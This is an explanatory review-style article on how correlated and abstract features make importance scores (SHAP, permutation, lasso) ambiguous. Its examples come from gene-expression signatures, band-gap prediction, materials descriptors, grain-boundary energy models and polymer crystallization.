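| A, B or both | 16% |
| A and C | 20.5% |
| B and C | 20.5% |
| A, B and C | 20.5% |

Both {A, C} and {B, C} are Markov boundaries, and they would predict relapse equally well even with unlimited data. The correlation between A and B is only 0.75, so a filter that removes near-duplicates could easily keep both. They are interchangeable only for predicting relapse, because A affects the risk only through whether it is high, which can be determined equally well from B.

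Suppose A causes relapse and also switches B on. A drug that blocks A would help patients, but blocking B would do nothing. A search could return {B, C}, which would predict relapse as well as these genes allow but leave out A, the drug target.

Statnikov and Aliferis tested whether this happens on a realistic scale by simulating data from a network modelled on real gene measurements. They used an algorithm called TIE*, which finds one boundary, removes some of its genes from the table, searches again, and keeps any new set that predicts equally well. The number of best-predicting signatures fell at first as they added patients, but it stayed between 160 and 644 from 4,500 patients up to 30,000.

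This is consistent with the 2006 estimate that several thousand patients would make lists more similar, because that estimate concerned the genes with the highest individual correlations. A ranking by correlation stabilizes with enough data unless there are exact ties, but the smallest sufficient set of genes can remain ambiguous no matter how much data is collected.

Real datasets have further sources of ambiguity. Statnikov and Aliferis list nine in total, including unmeasured variables, processing steps that make genes look more correlated than they are, and chips that carry several probes for the same gene.

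### Prediction without causes

A signature can still be useful in a clinic. The 70-gene signature became a commercial test, and a doctor deciding on chemotherapy needs an accurate risk estimate, not an explanation of the risk. Ein-Dor and colleagues recommend separating the search for a prognostic test from the search for genes that control the spread of cancer. Venet and colleagues likewise say that their results have no bearing on clinical usefulness. They also stress that they haven't shown that proliferation drives the disease.

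A common defence of the lists is that they contain different genes from the same biological pathways. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (2008) supports this by comparing the 70-gene signature with one based on wound healing. They shared only two genes, but both contained unusually many genes from the same 142 gene sets from earlier cancer research. However, two lists that both track proliferation would probably overlap in this way even if they were designed to study different mechanisms.

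If pathways are more stable than genes, one could select pathways instead. In *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics*, Abraham, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2010) replaced single genes with summary statistics for predefined gene sets and reported more stable signatures. We would expect this from the averaging formula, since a summary of many genes contains less noise than any one of them.

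Combining genes by pathway or network did not lead to better predictions. In *A Critical Evaluation of Network and Pathway-Based Classifiers for Outcome Prediction*, Staiger, Cadot and colleagues (2012) noted that many studies claimed gains in accuracy from this approach, but that the gains were difficult to assess. In *Current composite-feature classification methods do not outperform simple single-genes classifiers*, Staiger, Cadot and colleagues (2013) concluded that the existing methods had no advantage over single genes for breast cancer prognosis. Grouping genes may still be worthwhile for a more stable explanation.

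### Stability checks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often report how consistently a method selects each gene, but a method that ignores the outcome can easily be consistent. Ranking genes alphabetically, for example, would give the same order every time. *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, published in February 2026, compares selection methods on breast cancer data that combine DNA, RNA and protein measurements. Highly variable gene selection gave perfectly consistent rankings. It normally ranks genes by how much their activity varies between samples, without using survival data.

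Checks on methods that do use the outcome are more informative. *A transparent 13-gene transcriptomic candidate signature for cervical neoplastic spectrum* (October 2026) reports refitting a model of cervical disease 50 times. Five of the 13 genes appeared in every model, while the least stable appeared in 38 percent. Those five genes separated the classes about as well as all 13, with an AUC of 0.931 against 0.924. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random case above a random non-case.) The researchers caution that they chose the five genes using the same patients, so the comparison can't establish that the shorter list is equivalent.

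SHAP rankings can look stable when the inputs are ordinary clinical measurements. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* (February 2026) used 100 resamples of 165 training patients. The same five features, including two blood markers of inflammation or tissue damage, made the top five in at least 98 of them. The paper's listed steps compute SHAP values for the best model on each resample but don't include retraining it. If the model stayed the same, the check couldn't detect how retraining changes the rankings.

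Another approach is to discard unstable genes before computing any SHAP values. *Mechanistically informed machine learning links non-canonical TCA cycle activity to Warburg metabolism* (December 2025), a study of cancer cell lines, kept only the genes that its models selected in at least 70 percent of ten cross-validation rounds. This removes genes selected by chance, but it can also remove important genes that have a substitute. If a model chose gene A in half of the rounds, gene B in the other half, and gene C, the weakest predictor of the three, in at least 70 percent, only C would be kept.

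Averaging SHAP values over many models, as DASH does, avoids that loss. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, a May 2026 review, describes an R package called shapley that also gives the better models more weight and reports confidence intervals. Genes A and B would each get a moderate average score, with wide variation between models, so a biologist would at least see both.

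## Band-gap and other materials models with overlapping physical descriptors

Overlap among gene measurements comes mostly from biology, but materials researchers often create it themselves by calculating dozens of features from the same few facts about a compound's atoms. Each feature has a clear physical meaning, yet several can carry almost the same information.

### Eighteen features for one energy gap

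The band gap of a solid is the energy an electron needs to move from the filled energy levels to the empty ones, where it can carry a current. Metals have no gap, and good insulators have a wide one. Researchers usually calculate the gap using density functional theory with an approximation called PBE, which is fast but tends to underestimate it. For calcium titanate (CaTiO₃), PBE gives 2.4 electronvolts (eV). A method called GW, which needs far more computation, gives 4.5 eV and generally agrees much better with experiments.

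Lee and Miyamoto (2025), in *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features*, predicted the GW gap from 18 features that take less computation to obtain. Four come from density functional theory: the PBE gap, the gap from another approximation, mBJ, the volume per atom, and the cohesive energy that holds the atoms together. The other 14 need only the chemical formula and tabulated properties of the elements. They are the mean and standard deviation, across the atoms in the formula, of seven properties: oxidation number, atomic number, period, atomic mass, radius, electronegativity and ionization energy.

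The model was a support vector regression, which here predicts a compound's gap from its similarity to the training compounds. The data covered 270 compounds of two or three elements, and Lee and Miyamoto repeated the training on 20 random splits. They also calculated the GW gaps of 40 compounds outside the training domain, all containing transition metals or more than three elements. The root-mean-square error was 0.247 eV on ordinary test compounds and 0.460 eV on the 40 others.

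Atomic number and atomic mass rise together through the periodic table, so their standard deviations within a compound, σ(Z) and σ(m), are also closely related, with a correlation of 0.995 over the 270 compounds. In calcium titanate, the atomic numbers are 20, 22 and three 8s, which gives σ(Z) = 6.4, while σ(m) = 13.9. Replacing calcium with the heavier strontium raises σ(Z) to 11.9 and σ(m) to 28.3.

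### Two large scores that cancel

With all 18 features in the model, σ(m) had the third-highest average absolute SHAP value, 0.67 eV, and σ(Z) was also in the top five. But their SHAP values had opposite signs, so when one raised a predicted gap, the other lowered it. Compounds with a larger σ(m) tend to have smaller gaps, yet the feature's SHAP values rose as σ(m) increased. Permutation importance also ranked both features high.

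Lee and Miyamoto calculated marginal SHAP values, which can be large and opposite for nearly identical features, as with the model 10x₁ − 9x₂. To approximate the pair's overall contribution, suppose a linear model gives the two features, scaled to a variance of 1, weights of a and −a. With a correlation of 0.995, their difference has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1, so their combined effect is a tenth the size of either separate contribution. If the separate contributions each average 0.67 eV in size, the combined effect is about 0.07 eV.

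When Lee and Miyamoto retrained the model without σ(Z), σ(m) fell from third place to 15th and its score from 0.67 to 0.03 eV. Its permutation score also dropped sharply.

The same pattern appeared in a lasso, which kept about 17 of the 18 features and gave σ(Z) and σ(m) large coefficients with opposite signs. A lasso penalizes large coefficients, so the slight difference between the two features must have helped it fit the training compounds. Deleting σ(Z) did not raise the main model's error on test compounds, so the difference did not improve that model's predictions.

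### Which feature to delete

Lee and Miyamoto recommend deleting strongly correlated features before computing importance scores. They started with the most correlated pair, trained the model without each feature in turn, and compared the errors over the 20 splits. If the errors differed significantly at the 99 percent level, they deleted the feature whose removal gave the lower error. If not, they deleted the feature with the weaker correlation with the GW gap. They then moved to the next pair. The table gives the seven deletions in order, with errors in eV.

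| Kept | Deleted | Correlation | Error without the kept feature | Error without the deleted feature | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean atomic number | Mean atomic mass | 1.00 | 0.252 | 0.252 | Tie-break |
| σ(m) | σ(Z) | 1.00 | 0.245 | 0.246 | Tie-break |
| PBE gap | mBJ gap | 0.97 | 0.387 | 0.255 | Error |
| Mean atomic number | Mean period | 0.97 | 0.262 | 0.263 | Tie-break |
| Mean electronegativity | Mean ionization energy | 0.95 | 0.268 | 0.251 | Error |
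| Spread of electronegativity | Spread of ionization energy | 0.88 | 0.271 | 0.258 | Tie-break |
| Mean atomic number | Volume per atom | 0.77 | 0.252 | 0.255 | Tie-break |

Lee and Miyamoto next tried removing the spread of electronegativity, which has a correlation of 0.73 with the PBE gap. This made the model significantly worse than the original, so they kept it and stopped with 11 features.

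A high correlation between two features is not enough to justify deleting one of them. The calculated PBE and mBJ gaps have a correlation of 0.97 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.98 with the GW gap. Yet the error is about 50 percent higher without the PBE gap than without the mBJ gap. An analyst who deleted one feature from every pair correlated above 0.9, without retraining, could easily have discarded the PBE gap.

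In *Unveiling the Core of Materials Properties via SISSO and Sensitivity Analysis*, Foppa and Scheffler (2026) object to deleting correlated features before training because the useful information may lie in a combination of them, such as their difference. For example, if two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and the outcome is exactly their difference, then either feature alone explains 5 percent of the outcome's variance, while the two together explain all of it. Retraining the model without a feature before deciding to delete it would reveal this loss, but applying a fixed correlation cut-off would not.

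### Fewer features outside the training domain

In the 11-feature model, the PBE gap had the highest permutation score, 2.91 eV. The mean and spread of electronegativity and the mean oxidation number each scored between 0.28 and 0.35 eV, and the other seven features scored 0.08 eV or less. The same four features had the highest SHAP values. Lee and Miyamoto averaged the two scores, ranked the features, and retrained the model on progressively shorter lists.

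| Number of features | Error on ordinary test compounds (eV) | Error outside the training domain (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.247 | 0.460 |
| 11 | 0.255 | 0.457 |
| 9 | 0.253 | 0.483 |
| 8 | 0.266 | 0.398 |
| 7 | 0.260 | 0.335 |
| 5 | 0.254 | 0.348 |
| 4 | 0.289 | 0.427 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.483 |

Deleting the seven correlated features had almost no effect on either error. Later, cutting the list from 11 features to between five and seven reduced the error outside the training domain. The study is therefore good evidence that a short list can generalize better, but not that removing correlation was the reason.

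The ranking did help to choose the list. Lee and Miyamoto also trained models on 80 random feature sets that all included the PBE gap. Some of these models had errors below 0.30 eV on ordinary test compounds but above 0.45 eV outside the domain. A five-feature set that another group chose by physical reasoning came closer to that list's accuracy, with errors of 0.299 and 0.369 eV on the same two tests. It shared only three features with the list from the importance scores, so more than one short list works fairly well.

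The fifth feature on their list was the spread of the elements' periods. Its correlation with the GW gap is only −0.11, but adding it to the other four features lowered the error from 0.289 to 0.254 eV. Lee and Miyamoto found that the four-feature model tended to overestimate the gap when the elements came from very different periods. The tie-breaking rule, which is based on each feature's own correlation with the gap, would probably have deleted this feature if it had been in a highly correlated pair.

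### What the deletions leave arbitrary

Lee and Miyamoto write that removing correlated features is essential for a "true and reliable picture of feature contributions". They are right that neither σ(Z) nor σ(m) is essential for prediction, since the five-feature model omits both and is nearly as accurate as the original on ordinary test compounds. However, the spread of periods may supply some of the same information.

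The scores of 0.67 and 0.03 eV for σ(m) describe different models. The first model responded strongly to σ(m) when σ(Z) stayed fixed. In the second, σ(m) also serves as a proxy for σ(Z), which had been removed. The selection rule kept σ(m) because its correlation with the GW gap was −0.37, against −0.35 for σ(Z). A different rule could have put atomic number in the final ranking instead of atomic mass, with no meaningful change in accuracy.

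The choice between correlated features matters more when the one kept scores high. Mean electronegativity is among the top four features, while mean ionization energy, whose correlation with it is 0.95, is missing from the ranking. The retraining test supports only the conclusion that electronegativity was the more useful of the two alongside the other features then in the model. It doesn't show that electronegativity controls the gap and ionization energy doesn't, though a reader might conclude that from the ranking.

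Lee and Miyamoto checked how much their tie-breaking rule mattered by trying another, which deleted whichever feature the others could predict better. This rule removed mean atomic number instead of volume per atom. The errors of the two 11-feature models were 0.252 and 0.255 eV, and both rules led to the same final five features.

Xia, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning of formation energies and band gaps in hybrid perovskites*, used the reverse order, taking the ten features with the highest SHAP values and then deleting the lower-ranked member of each strongly correlated pair. For the band gap, this removed two of three features that compare the sizes of the same atoms, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.96 in absolute value. Ranking first is risky because two cancelling features like σ(Z) and σ(m) could displace more useful ones from the top ten, and later deletions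 wouldn't bring those back. Xia and colleagues also seem not to have applied the procedure consistently, since one of the deleted features, a ratio of atomic radii, still appears in their formula for the band gap.

### Rankings that pass a retraining test

Importance scores can also work well with overlapping features. In *Compiling Chemical Knowledge into Executable Descriptors for Materials Prediction*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a crystal that exists only in a database could be made in a laboratory. They asked a language model 1,000 times for ten chemical rules that might indicate whether a crystal can be made, merged the 10,000 answers into 50 rules, and had another model turn each rule into a short program. Each program calculates one number from a crystal's structure and related data, and these 50 numbers are the features.

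Choi and colleagues trained random forests on about 90,000 crystals, some of which chemists had made. The rest had no reported synthesis but might still be makeable, so the researchers assumed that 5.67 percent of them were. They used this figure to estimate F1, which combines the share of makeable crystals the model finds with the share of its selections that are correct.

Impurity importance, SHAP values and permutation importance consistently ranked the same features highest. The top feature was the energy above the hull, which measures how much energy a crystal could release by turning into more stable substances. Choi and colleagues were cautious about small differences in rank among correlated or weak features.

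They then retrained the forests on features from the top or the bottom of the impurity ranking. The top ten reached an F1 of 0.816, which is 95 percent of the 0.856 reached with all 50. Accuracy rose more slowly as they added features from the bottom, so the ranking separated more useful features from less useful ones. This test supports the top ten as a group, but not their exact order. Agreement among the three scores is weaker evidence, because they all describe the same kind of forest and can share its bias toward some correlated features over others.

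Features describing geometry and composition alone nearly matched the full set on test crystals similar to the training data. But the full set did better on crystals with larger repeating units and on chemical families that Choi and colleagues had left out of training. Deleting features based on ordinary test error could therefore have removed the ones that helped on these less familiar crystals.

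This is the opposite of the band-gap result, where shorter feature lists did better outside the training domain. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Extra features make overfitting easy with about 200 training compounds, while a forest trained on 90,000 crystals can keep features that matter only occasionally with little harm.

Short lists can also be specific to one group of materials. In *Machine Learning Prediction for Fe(II) Spin-Crossover Complex in the Same Spin State*, Okawa and Miyao (2026) trained separate forests on high-spin and low-spin crystals to predict which iron compounds can switch between these two magnetic states. From each set of features, they deleted those with correlations of 0.90 or more, ranked the rest by impurity importance and retrained on the top five. The table shows the results for features describing the distances and angles between atoms,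 measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

| Features used | High-spin crystals | Low-spin crystals |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Top five for the same state | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Top five for the other state | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Okawa and Miyao chose the top five using all the crystals, including the test sets, so the scores in the second row are probably somewhat too high. The drop in the third row is still large. With features based on molecular fragments instead, the top five did worse than the full set on low-spin crystals (0.28 against 0.38).

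### High scores for features that add nothing

A new feature can rank high without improving a model. In *A critical assessment of bonding descriptors for predicting materials properties*, Naik, Dhamrait and colleagues (2026) tested whether new bonding features add anything to conventional ones, which come from a material's composition and structure. The bonding features describe properties of the chemical bonds in a solid, such as the strength of the strongest bond, and require a quantum-mechanical calculation.

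Their table had more than 2,500 columns. They reduced it in three steps:

1. Remove features that have the same value in more than 95 percent of the training rows.
2. Group features with correlations above 0.9 and keep the one with the largest variance from each group.
3. Run an all-relevant selection, similar to Boruta.

The second step is an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, because variance depends on units. Recording a length in picometres instead of ångströms multiplies its variance by 10,000. If the analyst first scales every feature to a variance of 1, the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

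The third step keeps the bonding features from being discarded just because conventional features carry similar information. Naik and colleagues then trained random forests and neural networks with and without the bonding features. They compared the errors over ten rounds of cross-validation, using a statistical test that accounts for the overlap between the training sets.

The bonding features helped most in predicting the stiffness of a material's stiffest bond, where they lowered the neural network's average error by 19.5 percent. They also significantly improved predictions of thermal conductivity and of resistance to compression and shear, but these gains were much smaller. For example, the random forest's error for thermal conductivity fell by 2.85 percent.

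Naik and colleagues counted an improvement as significant if either type of model passed the test at the 5 percent level. With 24 properties and two models, chance alone would produce two or three such results. About a third of the properties passed, several at the 1 percent level, so chance is unlikely to explain them all. But some gains are tiny. For one measure of how far atoms vibrate, the random forest's error fell from 0.076 to 0.075.

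Adding the bonding features did not clearly improve predictions of heat capacity, entropy and two related energies, although some ranked among the top features by SHAP and permutation importance. This is probably because they overlap with the conventional features. A random forest could predict several of the bonding features from the conventional ones with an R² above 0.9. A model given both kinds can use either, so the bonding features get credit for information the conventional ones already contained.

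Whether a feature appears useful also depends on which other features the model includes. In earlier work that used few other features, members of the same group found that the strength of the strongest bond helped to predict a material's highest vibration frequency. Adding the bonding features to the larger set of conventional features lowered the neural network's error by about 5 percent, which was no longer statistically significant.

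### Delete, group or keep and test

Deleting features makes sense when the aim is a model that is simpler or takes less computation to use. Dropping the mBJ gap saves a separate calculation for every new compound, while dropping σ(Z) saves almost nothing, because it comes straight from the periodic table. Lee and Miyamoto's rule doesn't account for this difference. Retraining before each deletion is safer than using a fixed cut-off, but it takes more computation. Lee and Miyamoto's tuning procedure fits 72,000 small models for one set of features, which is manageable with 270 compounds but would be difficult with the 2,500 columns that Naik and colleagues started from.

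Grouping correlated features suits a reader who wants to know what kind of information a model uses. *Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance*, a 2026 cement study, sums SHAP values within such groups for this reason. For σ(Z) and σ(m), summing the signed values for each compound would show their small combined effect without removing either feature. But a group score for the PBE and mBJ gaps would hide the real difference between them.

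Keeping all the features and testing them is the most direct way to find out whether one of them, or a whole set, adds predictive information, but it doesn't produce a unique list of important features. Foppa and Scheffler used SISSO, a program that searches a huge number of formulas, to predict the spacing between atoms in 4,583 perovskites, a family of crystals. They gave it 23 features, and the best formula used nine. The second-best formula had practically the same error, but it replaced the radius of a charged atom with the radius of the same atom when neutral.

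To score the features, Foppa and Scheffler calculated how much each formula's output changes when one feature changes by a standard deviation and the others stay fixed. The two radii received similar scores in their respective formulas, which helps show that they are interchangeable. But the scores still change from formula to formula, so the analysis does not fully resolve the non-uniqueness, contrary to what the abstract suggests. The analysis also treats nuclear charge and atomic radius as separately adjustable, although a chemist can change them only by choosing a different element.

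A physical calculation can test what a feature represents in a model. Mahshook and Banerjee (2026), in *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification*, trained a random forest to predict spin Hall conductivity, which measures how strongly an electric current produces a sideways flow of electron spin. They found that the model's use of one feature, the average number of electrons in certain outer orbitals, had become tied to the presence of platinum in the training data, so they expected the model to underrate good materials without platinum. A quantum-mechanical calculation for one such compound, HgOsPb₂, gave nearly four times the value the model predicted.

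That result fits their explanation, but one compound isn't enough to show how much of the error came from the link with platinum. High values were rare in the training data, and models often underestimate rare high values anyway. Calculations for more compounds, with and without platinum, would distinguish between the two explanations.

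## Grain-boundary models whose inputs have no plain meaning

The features in the band-gap models overlapped, but a chemist could say what each one measured. Models of grain boundaries often use abstract features, so a metallurgist may learn nothing useful from even a correct and stable importance score.

### Turning atoms into a table

Most metals consist of many small crystals, called grains. The atoms in each grain form a regular lattice, but neighbouring lattices point in different directions, so the atoms where two grains meet can't fit both. This mismatched layer is a grain boundary. Its energy is how much more energy its atoms have than atoms deep inside a crystal, divided by the boundary's area.

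A model can't simply take the atoms' coordinates as its features. Rotating the metal changes the coordinates but not the energy. Boundaries also contain different numbers of atoms, whereas most models need the same number of features in every row. Owens and colleagues divide the solution into three steps:

1. Describe the surroundings of each atom with a fixed number of features.
2. Transform the resulting table, which has one row per atom, into a list of the same length for every boundary. The simplest way is to average each column.
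3. Fit a model that predicts the energy from this list.

They compared different choices for each step on 7,174 simulated aluminium boundaries. These came from a database of 7,304, but some of the programs couldn't handle boundaries with 35,000 or more atoms, so they left those out. The energies also came from simulations, which used an approximate formula for the forces between atoms.

### What the encodings measure

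Each of the standard shapes that SOAP (smooth overlap of atomic positions) fits to an atom's blurred neighbours combines a radial function, numbered n, which varies with distance, and an angular pattern of degree l, which varies with direction. SOAP then multiplies the amounts of different shapes together in a way that gives the same result however the surroundings are turned. If the blurs shrink to points, each feature is, up to a constant,

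p(n, n′, l) = the sum, over all pairs of neighbours j and k, of gₙ(distance to j) × gₙ′(distance to k) × P_l(cos θ),

where gₙ is a radial function, θ is the angle between the two neighbours as seen from the central atom, and P_l is a standard polynomial of degree l. Each pair of neighbours forms a triangle with the central atom, so *Compressing local atomic neighbourhood descriptors* (2021) calls the full set of features "effectively a histogram of triangles". Owens and colleagues used 12 radial functions and degrees from 0 to 12. That makes 78 pairs of radial functions and 13 degrees, or 1,014 features.

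The atomic cluster expansion (ACE) also uses radial functions and angular patterns, but can combine three or more neighbours at a time. Strain functionals treat the surroundings as a distorted crystal and measure the distortion, such as how much the lattice has stretched or sheared. Atom-centred symmetry functions add up chosen functions of the distances and angles to an atom's neighbours.

The centrosymmetry parameter is much simpler. It is zero in a perfect aluminium crystal, where every neighbour of an atom has another directly opposite it, and grows as these pairs become less symmetric.

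### A thousand features or one

The table shows the results of averaging over atoms and then fitting a linear regression.

| Encoding | Features | Average error (mJ/m²) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 1,014 | 3.9 | 0.99 |
| Atomic cluster expansion | 121 | 6.9 | 0.97 |
| Strain functionals | 36 | 8.4 | 0.96 |
| Atom-centred symmetry functions | 37 | 18.1 | 0.81 |
| Centrosymmetry parameter | 1 | 24.2 | 0.67 |

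The average energy was 497 mJ/m², and many boundaries were close to it. Even a SOAP model that Owens and colleagues trained on shuffled energies had an average error of only 47 mJ/m², so an error of 24 is less impressive than it looks. But the centrosymmetry model is a single line that anyone can read:

energy = 280 × (average centrosymmetry parameter) + 173.

The less symmetrical the atoms' surroundings are on average, the higher the energy. SOAP cuts the error by more than 80 percent, but its formula has about a thousand terms.

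Owens and colleagues tried to shorten the formula with a lasso, which still kept 209 SOAP terms at an R² of about 0.95. A lasso chooses somewhat arbitrarily among terms that nearly duplicate each other, so another sample might give a different 209. A stronger penalty left only four SOAP terms or two strain functionals, and R² fell to 0.43 in both cases. They note that the centrosymmetry parameter alone does better.

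That comparison understates how accurate the short lists can be, because a lasso also shrinks the weights of the terms it keeps. The last strain functional to drop out has, by itself, an R² of 0.72 with the energy, so refitting the two-term model without the penalty should give an R² of at least 0.72. An accurate SOAP model might also need fewer than 209 terms after refitting, though probably still too many to read.

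### A correct score that explains nothing

Suppose a SHAP analysis correctly ranks the SOAP feature p(3, 7, 8) first, meaning that the model's predictions depend on it more than on any other feature. A metallurgist would still want to know what to look for in the metal.

The polynomial P₈ changes sign eight times between 0 and 180 degrees. Where both radial functions are positive, the feature could rise because more pairs of neighbours form a right angle or a straight line with the atom, or because fewer are 70 degrees apart. The radial functions also change sign with distance, which can reverse each of these effects. Owens and colleagues point out that SOAP mixes radial and angular information in this way, whereas strain functionals keep them separate. An analyst can tell which angular degree matters in a SOAP model, but can't get finer detail than that.

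SOAP and ACE also discard orientation. This helps a model predict energy, which doesn't change when the whole sample rotates. But it also prevents the features from showing whether a distortion runs along the boundary or across it.

Averaging then hides which atoms are responsible. A feature's average over 1,000 atoms rises by 0.1 if the feature rises by 0.1 for every atom, or if it rises by 1 for 100 atoms and stays the same for the rest. A metallurgist might treat these two boundaries differently, because the first is slightly strained throughout and the second has 100 badly misplaced atoms.

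Some transforms keep the features of selected real atoms, which an analyst can inspect, but with SOAP none of these reached an R² above 0.58. Averaging probably did better because the energy is a sum over atoms. Owens and colleagues suggest that another transform might suit properties such as fracture, which can depend on the most extreme atoms. They didn't tune the alternatives, so averaging's advantage may be smaller than it appears.

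Learned encodings can be even harder to trace. Graph2vec, one of the encodings tested, represents a boundary as a network of neighbouring atoms and converts the network into 128 numbers. The version in the study provides no way to trace any of these numbers back to a part of the network.

These problems matter little to someone who only needs predictions. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (Jablonka, Ongari and colleagues, 2020) argues that good predictions from a black box are far better than none, but adds that predicting numbers without understanding them defeats the goal of science. In its outline of a machine-learning project, interpretation is the last step and comes well after the choice of features. That choice therefore limits what importance scores can explain.

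### Features designed to have a meaning

Strain functionals address the problem at the first step. *Application of Strain Functionals for Physics Informed Machine Learning* (Kober, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents them as an alternative to SOAP, which it describes as having "no direct physical interpretation". Kober and two other developers of strain functionals also co-wrote the aluminium study, so they had an interest in its result.

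Owens and colleagues ranked the 36 strain functionals in two ways. They increased the lasso penalty until only a few terms were left, and they computed SHAP values for an Extra Trees model, a relative of the random forest. Four terms appeared in the top five of both rankings.

| Term | What it measures | Lasso rank | SHAP rank | Effect on predicted energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4I8 | Density of the surroundings, with more weight on distant neighbours | 1 | 1 | Lowers it |
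| P1I0 | Change in density from one side of the atom to the other | 2 | 3 | Raises it |
| P2I0 | Amount of shear | 3 | 2 | Raises it |
| P4I9 | Direction of shear relative to the local lattice | 4 | 5 | Lowers it |
| O2I0 | Direction of shear relative to the boundary | 5 | – | Raises it |
| P3I4 | Change in stretching from place to place | – | 4 | Raises it |

A metallurgist can interpret this list. The top term suggests that loosely packed boundaries have more energy, which fits an earlier finding that energy rises with the extra volume a boundary takes up. P1I0 and P3I4 both measure how conditions change across an atom's surroundings. Owens and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions need these gradients as well as the strain itself. They expect strong gradients in boundaries made of rows of dislocations (line-shaped defects in a crystal). The direction of shear may matter because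 aluminium is slightly stiffer in some directions than in others.

The evidence is weaker for the two direction terms, which have almost no correlation with energy on their own. O2I0's lasso coefficient has the opposite sign to its weak correlation with energy. Another density term, P2I2, is more strongly correlated with energy than P4I9 but appears in neither top five, probably because P4I8 already supplies most of the same information. P2I2's absence doesn't show that density close to the atom is unimportant.

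If both lists were random, they would share at least four terms only about once in 2,400 times, so the agreement is good evidence that the two models found the same patterns in the data. The terms are meaningful because of how the developers defined the strain functionals before anyone trained a model, not because the lists agree. A lasso and SHAP could agree just as well on p(3, 7, 8) without helping the metallurgist understand it.

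The two rankings agree less as the lists get longer, and a third model, a Bayesian linear regression, gave some terms the opposite effect on energy. Owens and colleagues attribute the reversal to rescaling the features before fitting that model. But rescaling alone can't reverse the sign of a weight in an ordinary linear regression, so overlap between the terms probably contributed. Owens and colleagues also warn that all these models find correlations, not causes.

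Strain functionals have also worked on copper. *Learning from metastable grain boundaries* (2024) reports good predictions for about 5,000 boundaries from only 19 of these features.

### Polymer crystals and familiar measurements

Importance scores are easier to use when researchers know what the features mean. In *Machine Learning Workflow for Analysis of High-Dimensional Order Parameter Space*, Tourani, Edwards and Khomami (2025) simulated molten polyethylene as it cooled and partly crystallized, to find a reliable way to tell which atoms belonged to a crystal. Polymer scientists usually apply a cut-off to a single measurement, called an order parameter, but the result for atoms at folds and on crystal surfaces depends on which order parameter they use.

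Tourani and colleagues computed about a dozen of these measurements for each atom. They grouped the atoms with a clustering algorithm, labelled the groups crystalline or amorphous, and trained classifiers to reproduce the labels. Forward selection stopped improving after three features:

- q₆, which measures how regular a pattern the directions to an atom's neighbours form.
- Local entropy, which measures the disorder in the distances between nearby atoms.
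- p₂, which measures how closely neighbouring chain segments line up.

The same three features ranked highest by SHAP value and in the importance scores of three types of classifier. They were also the only features that still carried information about the labels at every stage once all the others were known. The methods may have agreed partly because the features overlapped much less than in the earlier cases. For most pairs, one feature explained only 10 to 30 percent of the other's variance.

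These features use similar mathematics to SOAP's but are easier to read because of what they measure. The feature p₂ is the average of (3cos²θ − 1)/2, the same polynomial that SOAP uses for degree 2, but here θ is the angle between two chain segments, so a value of 1 means that the chains are parallel. Similarly, q₆ uses angular patterns of degree 6, but it measures something that scientists already wanted to know.

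SHAP values can therefore explain the model's label for an individual atom. For one atom at the edge of a crystal, low entropy and fairly good alignment counted towards a crystalline label, but high enthalpy (a measure of local energy) and an irregular pattern of neighbours outweighed them, so the model classified it as amorphous. A polymer scientist can look at that atom in the simulation and judge whether the explanation makes sense.

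However, the labels came from clustering the same features that the classifiers used, so the scores show which measurements best reproduce the clusters, not which ones best identify crystals by an independent standard. The clustering step also included extra entropy measurements, taken at different distances from each atom. Tourani and colleagues left these out of the later steps to avoid favouring entropy, but the measurements could already have biased the labels towards it. A manual check gives some reassurance, since only 6 of 400 atoms near the border between the clusters were clearly mislabelled.

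Tourani and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the three features at different times. In long chains, entropy had the largest weight when crystals first formed, and q₆ did by the middle of their growth. They infer that a drop in disorder is the clearest early sign of a crystal and that regular symmetry develops later, which other simulations could test. But a model fitted at the midpoint still classified atoms very well at the other times, with an AUC above 0.98. Quite different weights can therefore give similar predictions, so the change in weights is weaker evidence for a change in the physics.

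### Getting back to the atoms

An abstract feature would be more useful if an analyst could convert it back into an arrangement of atoms. *FUCrIMODo* (Böhm, Kuban and Draxl, 2026) did this for averaged SOAP features. The program starts with random crystals, computes the features of each, and repeatedly alters and combines the crystals whose features are closest to the target. The user supplies the chemical elements and the number of atoms in the crystal's repeating unit.

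The program recovered 905 of 958 known crystals (94 percent), so averaging doesn't always destroy the information about a structure. But none of these crystals had more than ten atoms in its repeating unit, and the success rate fell from nearly 100 percent for up to five atoms to just over 80 percent for ten. Böhm and colleagues explain that averaging loses more information for larger structures. A grain boundary with 30,000 atoms has 90,000 coordinates, and about a thousand averages can't determine them all unless the arrangement is highly regular.

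Nigam, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing local environments from concise atomistic representations*, reconstructed the surroundings of single atoms without averaging, using much shorter lists of features than SOAP normally has. They started with the neighbours in random positions and moved them to make the features match the target. This succeeded for 67 percent of atoms with 9 features based on pairs of neighbours, and for 90 percent with 35 features based on groups of three.

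They also found clearly different arrangements with almost identical features. In one case, even features based on groups of four could not distinguish two sets of seven neighbours. A model using only those features would have to predict nearly the same energy for both. More detailed radial functions partly separated the two sets, so standard SOAP features may have this problem in fewer cases.

Another experiment by Nigam and colleagues shows why it can be misleading to ask what happens when a feature rises slightly. They took two arrangements of six neighbours, a triangular prism and an octahedron. Twisting one triangle of atoms turns the first into the second. The researchers instead changed the features from one arrangement's values to the other's in 20 equal steps and reconstructed the atoms at each step. Many of the intermediate reconstructions had only four or five neighbours. A small,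 smooth change in the features can therefore correspond to an abrupt change in the atoms, or to no possible arrangement. SHAP's marginal version has a similar problem, since it changes some SOAP features while holding others fixed.

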